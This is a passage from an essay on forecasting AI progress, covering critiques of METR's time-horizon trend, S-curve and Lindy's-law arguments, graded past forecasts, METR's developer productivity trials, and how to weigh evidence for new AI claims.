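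The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for such errors. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If METR's times are all twice as long as they should be, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would change if the error grew with the length of the task, for instance because METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test that. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Since 2024 it was 109 days on METR's old tasks, rather than 89.

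Equal steps on the chart may not be equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold rise. They do not dispute the exponential growth so far, but they warn that difficulty may rise faster or slower with length among tasks longer than today's, so the line could bend without any change in the pace of AI progress.

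The tasks also differ from ordinary work because a program must be able to grade them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own real work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

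A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, real work would reach any given horizon about 18 months after the tests do. That delay would not refute the trend. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period, but if the slower growth continues, METR's doubling time is the wrong one to use for real work.

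### Every exponential flattens

Critics of such charts often say that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts like an exponential and then levels off. The total number of people who have caught a disease follows this curve, because fewer people are left to infect as an epidemic spreads.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander accepts that curves eventually bend, but replies that we can't tell from this when they will. He gives examples of forecasters who expected the bend too early. The United Nations has repeatedly predicted that the decline in some countries' birth rates was about to slow, but it continued at the same pace. The International Energy Agency kept predicting in its yearly *World Energy Outlook* that the growth of solar power would level off, but solar power kept growing. Birth rates must stop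 falling some day, and South Korea's may have done so last year, but Colombia's and Chile's are still falling.

Alexander picked these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so the cases can't show how often people predict a bend too early. His post also has an example of the opposite mistake, extending a trend after it has stopped. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, from propellers to jets, until it reached about 3,500 km/h. No government or company wanted to pay for anything faster, and forecasts that kept extending the curve have been wrong since.

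### The Pennsylvania curve

Alexander's favourite example is the preprint by Ge and colleagues, who work at the University of Pennsylvania. In February 2026 they took METR's horizons for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-curve:

horizon = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−speed × (date − midpoint))).

Growth along an S-curve speeds up until the midpoint and then slows down. METR had said that the midpoint of any such curve lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months in the past. They state no ceiling, but an S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. METR's best results on either side of that date were 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, so their curve's ceiling was a little over three hours.

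Ge and colleagues' answer differs from METR's partly because they measured errors differently. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of one-third counts equally for every system. Ge and colleagues instead minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. An error of one-third is an hour for a three-hour horizon but only a minute for a three-minute one, so a few recent systems determine almost the whole curve. By this measure, the S-curve had an error of 27 and METR's line had an error of 340, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

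They also proposed a model in which a system's horizon is the product of two S-curves. One is for the basic language model. The other is for "reasoning", the training that teaches a model to work through a problem before answering, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. Growth in one can take over as the other slows, just as jets took over from propellers, so the product can look exponential for years. They put the midpoint of the curve for basic models at November 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning at June 2026. In this model, progress would then level off without another breakthrough of the same size. They considered both this and continued exponential growth plausible.

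According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on the day the preprint came out. METR added GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February. Even the low end of the range for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, was well above the S-curve's ceiling. There was already evidence against the curve in December, when METR published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which Cotra gives as about five hours. The preprint does not include Opus 4.5 among its 15 models.

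The new models refuted the single S-curve, though the foundation goes further and says they effectively debunked the paper. February's results could not test the model with two curves, because its forecast was much the same as METR's line until July 2026. The November results can test it. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from 59 minutes in February 2025, it would have reached about five hours by July 2026. The reasoning curve was then near its midpoint, so the model allowed roughly one more doubling, to about ten hours. A horizon of a working week is about four times that. METR has since changed its tasks, so the comparison is rough, but only a large error could reconcile the forecast with the results.

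METR says it does not fit S-curves because small changes in early data produce very different ceilings. On an S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the time horizon has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth is still 90% as fast as at the start, so a doubling time that began at 4 months is now only about 4.4. Nobody could detect that difference in METR's data, yet the horizon could double only about three more times before reaching the ceiling. A straight line on the chart is therefore almost no evidence against a bend in the next year or two.

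### How long a trend should last

For people who don't know what drives a trend, Alexander recommends a rule he calls Lindy's Law, that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has. Let *f* be the fraction of the trend's life that has passed. For every *f* years behind it, there are 1 − *f* years ahead. The trend will last at least *k* times its current age again if 1 − *f* is at least *k* × *f*, which means that *f* is at most 1 ÷ (1 + *k*). If the present is a random moment in the trend's life, *f* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so

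chance of lasting at least *k* times its age again = 1 ÷ (1 + *k*).

When *k* is 1, the chance is one half, so the median time remaining equals the trend's age. The average time remaining is infinite because the rule gives so much probability to extremely long lifetimes. Alexander gives the example of a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago. An hour is six times as long, so the chance that the geyser stays quiet for another hour is 1 in 7. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance of an eruption in the next hour is less than 1 in 800 million.

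Alexander dates the start of AI's rapid improvement to 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The chance that it lasts two more years is therefore 7/(7+2), or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance that it ends sooner.

The answer depends on the starting date. Alexander also mentions 2017 as a possible start, and one could just as well start in 2024, when the faster growth that METR found began.

| Trend began | Age | Chance that it ends within 2 years | Within 10 years |
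|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 53% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 59% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 83% |

The choice of trend matters even more. AI researchers have also gone 70 years without building a machine that matches people at everything. The rule, a close relative of the one Davidson started from and rejected, gives that trend a median of another 70 years. This is hard to reconcile with the rule's median of seven more years for the time-horizon trend, because doubling every seven months for that long would lengthen the time horizon from a working week to about 80 working years.

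The rule also assumes that trends have no typical lifespan. If it applied to people, an 80-year-old would have an even chance of living to 160. The formula comes from the family of Pareto distributions, in which the chance of survival is 1 ÷ (1 + *k*) raised to some power. Alexander assumes a distribution of this kind and admits that he doesn't know what it means for AI. His 22% comes from a power of 1, and a power of 2 would give 40%.

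People also don't come across trends at random moments. Hardly anyone makes a chart of growth that stopped after six months, and METR's chart became famous only after years of doublings. If people notice a trend only once it is at least halfway through, a seven-year-old trend has a 44% chance of ending within two years and can't last more than another seven. The bias could be in the opposite direction if people stop arguing about a trend once it is old and familiar.

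Alexander uses the rule to shift the burden of proof to anyone who says that AI will never reach some alarming level. He argues that they should either offer a model of what drives progress or explain why they expect the trend to end sooner than the rule implies. That is a fair reply to someone whose only argument is the slogan about sigmoids. But the rule doesn't support confident extrapolation, because under it a trend that began in 2019 has only a 58% chance of lasting five more years.

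### What drives the curve

A forecaster who knows why a curve is rising can ask whether the causes will continue. AI systems improve because companies use more computing power, find more efficient algorithms and obtain more or better training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, and that the time horizon doubles every four months as a result. If companies then stopped buying chips, only algorithms would still improve, and the horizon would double every eight months instead. A forecaster could not have predicted the timing or size of this slowdown from the chart alone.

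Alexander says forecasters understand some of these causes much better than others. They know what data centres cost and how companies build them, and those who study computing power think it can keep growing at the current rate for another few years. Forecasters are less sure how long researchers will keep finding new sources of data. Nobody really knows why larger systems keep getting better, or whether that might stop.

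*METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January figures, uses a causal argument to predict slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent fast growth to reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and learns from its successes. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for this can increase the amount fiftyfold by moving resources from elsewhere. Once the share reaches 50%, the company can only double it before needing more chips. The horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months in November, so the slowdown had not yet come, but the forecast also covers 2027.

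Reinforcement learning also helps explain why progress is uneven. It works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, the kinds of task on METR's original chart. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises how models did in November on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models had still improved at test design within a year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Anyone who extends the curve for checkable tasks to work like this assumes that reinforcement learning drives progress there too.

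Another causal argument implies that the curve will get steeper. If AI systems do more of the research, each generation could speed up work on the next, much as Yudkowsky argued about faster engineers and Moore's law. METR investigated this at Anthropic in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

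Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the acceleration was only about a year old, so Alexander's rule would give it an even chance of lasting another year. Outsiders also have little evidence to examine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

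## How forecasts about AI have turned out

Nobody knows yet whether AI research will keep speeding up, but many older forecasts about AI can now be checked because their dates have passed. If the hype heuristic is reliable, the people who expected less should usually have been more accurate. That may be true of forecasts about AI use but not of forecasts about AI capability.

### Competition maths, 2021 to 2023

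In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four tests each June for the next four years. One test was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions that his group had compiled. The best score at the time was 6.9%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and that the actual score was 50.3%.

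The record score came out on the day the forecasts were due to be settled. A day earlier the best score was about 7%, and the forecasts would have looked slightly too optimistic. But the forecasters also greatly underestimated progress on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, where they expected 57% and the best system reached 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of their forecasts. The forecasts were a little low for a test of understanding video and a little high for one of resisting images designed to fool the system.

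These forecasters used base rates, trend extrapolation and expert opinion, and Steinhardt had been surprised by how much progress they expected by 2025. He also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. The score reached in 2022 was already at the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

One reader suggested a reference class that would have helped: how fast scores rise after researchers publish a new test. On LAMBADA, a language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That is a single example, and the reader wanted someone to collect more.

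Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and that the MMLU result was at the 66th. He had looked at overall trends, listed specific improvements that researchers might make, and guessed how much each would add. Most of them happened, though he forgot that bigger models would also train on more data. The public forecasts on Metaculus did about as well as his, but the contest's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. Two good forecasts are too few to establish a track record, but some people had at least learned from the surprise of 2022 to expect more progress.

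### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on four AI questions.

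| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. Neither the superforecasters nor the experts did well on that question. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, while someone who had called the achievement impossible would have scored 1.

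The experts did better on all four questions. If the questions were independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be about 65 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. But all four depended on the same fast improvement in language models, so the true ratio is much closer to the 2 to 4 that a single question would give.

Some superforecasters may not have known about a new result on the MATH benchmark. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for the 2024 score was only 55%, just above the 50.3% that a system reached around the time they were answering. They later raised their forecasts, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress."

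The same people underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts did in both fields, which made them less accurate than the experts on AI and more accurate on climate technology.

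Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual also did not beat either of two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The no-change rule is the tournament's closest equivalent to Alexander's rock. It did well because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. It would have failed badly on the AI questions, since it would have forecast that the MATH score would stay at its 2022 level.

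### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict how AI would progress in 2025. Most of the 421 respondents were early in their careers, and half of the 421 thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

| | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
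|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
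| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These enthusiasts were nearly right on the tests. Their worst test error was on Cybench, where some expected companies to withhold high scores that might look dangerous. They were much further off on revenue, which was almost twice their forecast, partly because the survey gave an out-of-date starting figure. But even from the true figure of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, faster than the doubling or tripling that many respondents assumed.

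People who expected human-level AI before 2030 predicted higher test scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Accurately forecasting next year's scores is therefore weak evidence that someone's date for human-level AI is right. In the institute's 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risk of extinction.

Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421. She writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated AI's scores on nearly every test and greatly underestimated revenue, which she expected to reach $17 billion. She notes that the usual complaint is the opposite, that people underestimate test scores and overestimate usefulness.

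### Grading "AI 2027"

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made many predictions with specific dates, and its authors have graded them several times. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measure how fast each quantity moved compared with the scenario. At 75% of the predicted pace, for example, something the scenario put a year away would take 16 months. In February 2026 they estimated the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

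One large miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted a best score of 85% by the middle of 2025 and the actual best was 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo also thought AI was speeding up the work of AI companies' own programmers less than the scenario said, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the initial speedup. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also correctly predicted that personal-assistant agents would "struggle to get widespread usage."

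Later data showed progress closer to the scenario's pace. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70–90% of that pace in August. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic is right, AI's speedup of research is now five months ahead of the scenario. The forecasters are grading their own predictions, and the result depends on how they combine them. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%. But in every grade before November, progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, though never slow enough to make the scenario look absurd.

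### The expert panel and the forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of the panel's forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts. The best system scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, by the end of 2026, and the best system reached 53% a year early. Most panellists thought that METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate would reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

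Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions, including the Riemann hypothesis, that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) came closer. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help substantially, by 2040, and an early success doesn't refute that forecast.

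Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the most pessimistic about AI, followed by experts and then company leaders, who he says were a little too optimistic. He thinks anyone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and his conclusion fits his own argument from early 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he also reports where his own numbers were wrong, and his main examples are test scores.

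Cotra listed tasks that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and harder ones to which she gave a 20% chance. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports how she scored these forecasts in August.

| | Expected (80%) | Not expected (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Solve the hardest Olympiad problem: done | Write a paper for a top journal: done "in spirit" |
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at a new strategy game: not yet |
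| Events | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: nowhere near |

Cotra also made forecasts about video and game design, and judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, but roughly on schedule in practical tasks such as organising a wedding. Her results suggest that forecasters have underestimated AI most on tasks whose answers a program can check, and less on messy ones. She warns that she picked milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

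The panel has since raised its forecast of AI's importance by 2040, which it rates on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average rating among superforecasters, the more sceptical group, rose from 7.5 to 7.9 in nine months, while the experts' average rose from 7.9 to 8.1.

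### Driverless cars

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thought people expected far too much of robots and AI. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions and promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050. He predicted that a driverless taxi service with restrictions on weather and time of day would start in a big American city no earlier than 2022, and that ten big cities would have services no earlier than 2025.

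Both predicted dates were correct. The company Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, at night and in good weather. The industry's promises were much less accurate. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year.

Brooks also predicted that no driverless taxi would take passengers between arbitrary points in a major city, even within a limited area, before 2032. By mid-2024 anyone in San Francisco could hail a driverless Waymo across most of the city. The cars sometimes stop a short walk from the address, so a strict reader could say the points are not arbitrary, but on a plain reading Brooks was about eight years too pessimistic. In his January 2026 scorecard, he complains that the meaning of "self-driving" has changed. In 2018, he says, people meant a car that needed no human help,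 whereas today's cars have remote staff who watch and can step in.

"No earlier than" predictions fail only if something happens too soon, so every uneventful year counts as a success for Brooks. His record would look worse if he had also had to predict when things *would* happen. Still, Brooks easily beat the car companies on dates, and he drew on specific knowledge of how hard robotics is as well as general distrust.

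### Radiologists and programmers

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and the *New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had about 55% more of them than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been talking only about reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

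Hinton's forecast combined a claim about what AI would be able to do with advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on how hospitals would use it. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, and hospitals also need someone to talk to doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility. Even if an AI system had matched radiologists at reading every scan by 2021, the advice would still have been bad.

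In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger, marks both this forecast and Hinton's as misses. In October 2025 Amodei said his prediction had already come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it works with.

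Whether he was right depends on whose code he meant. If he meant all the world's code, he was clearly wrong. In February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's coding agent wrote about 4% of the changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. That figure leaves out other companies' tools and code pasted from chatbots, but those could hardly bring the total near 90%. If he meant Anthropic's code, he may have been right or a little early, depending on whether one counts short scripts that people run once and delete. Most people who heard "90% of the code" would have thought he meant all the world's code, so the Ledger's grade is fair.

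Even a correct figure would not show how much faster the programmers were working. Anthropic has reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that under standard economic models this implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion, and METR had already shown that counting lines of code can be misleading.

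### A trial with sixteen developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran the trial at METR between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, programs whose code anyone can read and improve. Each programmer listed jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the programmer could use AI for that job.

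The programmers were paid $150 an hour and did 136 jobs with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, and they mostly used an editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. They recorded their screens and reported their own working times. Because they had defined each job before the coin toss, they could not make AI look productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

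| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the programmers | −24% |
| The programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The programmers therefore expected a job that took 100 minutes without AI to take 76 minutes with it. It took 119, and afterwards they believed it had taken 80. They judged the jobs themselves reasonably well, since their forecasts of how long each would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged the effect of using AI.

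Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the programmers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were huge, the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them, and its work was unreliable. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up what it wrote. They also produced 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI.

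The study had only 16 programmers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues warn that AI may well have helped people on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and earlier experiments with simpler, artificial tasks had found large gains. The gap between the programmers' impressions and the measured effect matters more than the size of the slowdown, because many claims about AI and productivity rely on asking people how much it helps them.

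METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. This time the ten programmers who returned from the first trial were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect on speed.

METR doesn't trust these numbers, mainly because too many people refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The missing tasks are probably those where AI helps most, so METR thinks the real speed-up was larger than it measured. METR also distrusts the numbers because it had cut the pay to $50 an hour, and because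 people who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

The first trial was therefore a good reason to distrust productivity claims in mid-2025, but within a year it was a poor guide to current tools. Estimates for 2026 vary widely. Lifland and colleagues cite an April survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own coding speed-up at about four times. Kokotajlo's estimate is two times. The first trial is a good reason not to take the staff's figure at face value.

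### Has distrust worked better for use than for ability?

These cases suggest that distrust of hype has been a worse guide to AI's test scores than to its adoption and effects on productivity. To check this, the table lists distrust as having "helped" if lowering the forecast would have brought it closer to the outcome, and "hurt" if lowering it would have moved it further away. The table also includes two forecasts that the Ledger marks as missed: Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

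| Forecast | Distrust |
|---|---|
| **Ability** | |
| 2021 contest: MATH and MMLU | hurt |
| 2022 tournament: four AI questions | hurt |
| Survey for 2025: five tests | made little difference |
| *AI 2027*: software test in 2025 | helped |
| Expert panel: maths and coding | hurt |
| Cotra's milestones for 2026 | hurt |
| Musk: smarter than any human by 2025 | helped |
| **Use and effect** | |
| A million robotaxis in 2020 | helped |
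| No need for new radiologists | helped |
| 90% of code | helped |
| Altman: agents in the workforce in 2025 | helped |
| METR's first trial | helped |
| AI companies' revenue in 2025 | hurt |
| Share of work tasks done with AI in 2025 | hurt |

The last row comes from the expert panel. Todd reports that most panellists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

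Nine of the fourteen cases fit the pattern, four go against it, and one does neither. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because shuffling the thirteen clear results at random between the two halves of the table would produce a split at least this favourable to the pattern about 21% of the time. The cases also overlap, since several of the ability forecasts missed the same improvement in language models.

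A bigger problem is that different kinds of people made the two sets of forecasts. Most forecasts about ability came from people trying to win a contest or earn a good score. Four of the seven about use were bold public statements by executives or a famous scientist, which people remember because they failed. Distrust may have worked better in the second half of the table only because the forecasters there were more excitable.

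Comparing test and revenue forecasts by the same people removes that problem, and the pattern then mostly disappears. The 421 survey respondents were about right on test scores but predicted only half the actual revenue. Cotra and *AI 2027* both overestimated test scores and underestimated revenue, though *AI 2027* was close on revenue. The expert panel underestimated both.

Other effects fit the pattern better. The survey respondents expected three times as much public concern about technology as there was. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that reason in writing before they answer, and then AI agents. But he also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological worlds, and neither happened to the extent he feared. Todd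 adds that AI has had little visible effect on employment or economic growth so far, though he and most other forecasters had expected little effect by now.

The split between ability and use is therefore too crude. Forecasters have underestimated AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and how much people will pay for AI. They have overestimated changes that depend on institutions, public opinion or the physical world, and how much AI speeds up experts in work they already know well. This description fits the cases partly because it was drawn from them, so it needs testing on new ones. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduces the survey's next round, which covers test scores, revenue, productivity and public opinion, with questions closing at the end of December.

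### Was anyone using the hype heuristic?

Hardly any of these forecasters assumed that bold claims about AI were false. Steinhardt's contestants combined several methods. The superforecasters gave low probabilities, but we can't tell from those whether they distrusted hype, relied on slow trends or hadn't read the latest paper. Their errors are evidence against having low expectations of AI, but not against any particular reason for having them.

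Two sceptics came closer, though both know a great deal about AI, so neither was simply following a rule. Brooks set out to correct what he saw as excessive optimism, and he did well on most of his dates for cars. Gary Marcus, according to Todd, dismissed Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast of rapid progress in mathematics as "pure fantasy". Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw that progress.

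The rule's accuracy depends on which forecasts it is applied to. The Ledger collects the most sensational predictions about AI. Of the five it has settled, only the Olympiad gold medal came true, so rejecting all five would have been right four times. The annual State of AI Report makes about ten less sensational predictions each year and grades them itself. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Rejecting all of them would have been right between 33% and 52% of the time, depending on how the partly correct ones are counted, which is at best about as accurate as a coin toss.

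## When evidence should outweigh the base rate

When a company announces that its AI system has already done something, people can examine the evidence immediately, whereas they can't score a forecast until its date arrives. Someone who gives the announcement a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 to reach even odds. Press coverage may provide almost no evidence even after a year, but a good outside check can provide enough in a day.

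### Five questions about a new claim

A reader can first ask whether the evidence would exist even if the claim were hype. If so, it hardly changes the odds. Technical-looking evidence can be this weak. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so a claim that comes with Lean code looks impressive, but anyone can write some Lean code and call it a proof. *The Dissolution of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Hassanpour, 2025) offers a "formal Lean 4 proof" that the conjecture dissolves once people count 1 as a prime number.

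Passing an outside check makes a claim much more likely to be true, because false claims tend to fail such checks. If nobody can check a claim, the absence of a refutation means little. Many AI test scores are hard to check. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Epoch AI verified one AI test, found flaws in three, and had too little information to judge another four. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular programming test, are broken. Ganhotra (2026) proposes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that nobody should trust a table of scores unless its publishers also show how they audited the test, whether the answers had leaked, and how the systems did on a cleaned-up set of tasks.

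It also matters whether someone chose the test in advance. Suppose a system with some ability always passes a certain kind of test, and a system without the ability passes 5% of the time by luck. A pass on one test chosen beforehand has a likelihood ratio of 20. If a company instead runs 20 such tests and reports any that the system passes, a system without the ability will pass at least one 64% of the time. The likelihood ratio then falls to about 1.6.

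Several sources are better than one only if they are independent, whether they are researchers or computer programs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean's developers recommend checking a proof with several separately written programs, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. If two programs each accept a false proof one time in 1,000, both will accept it one time in a million if their faults are unrelated, but one time in 1,000 if they share the same fault.

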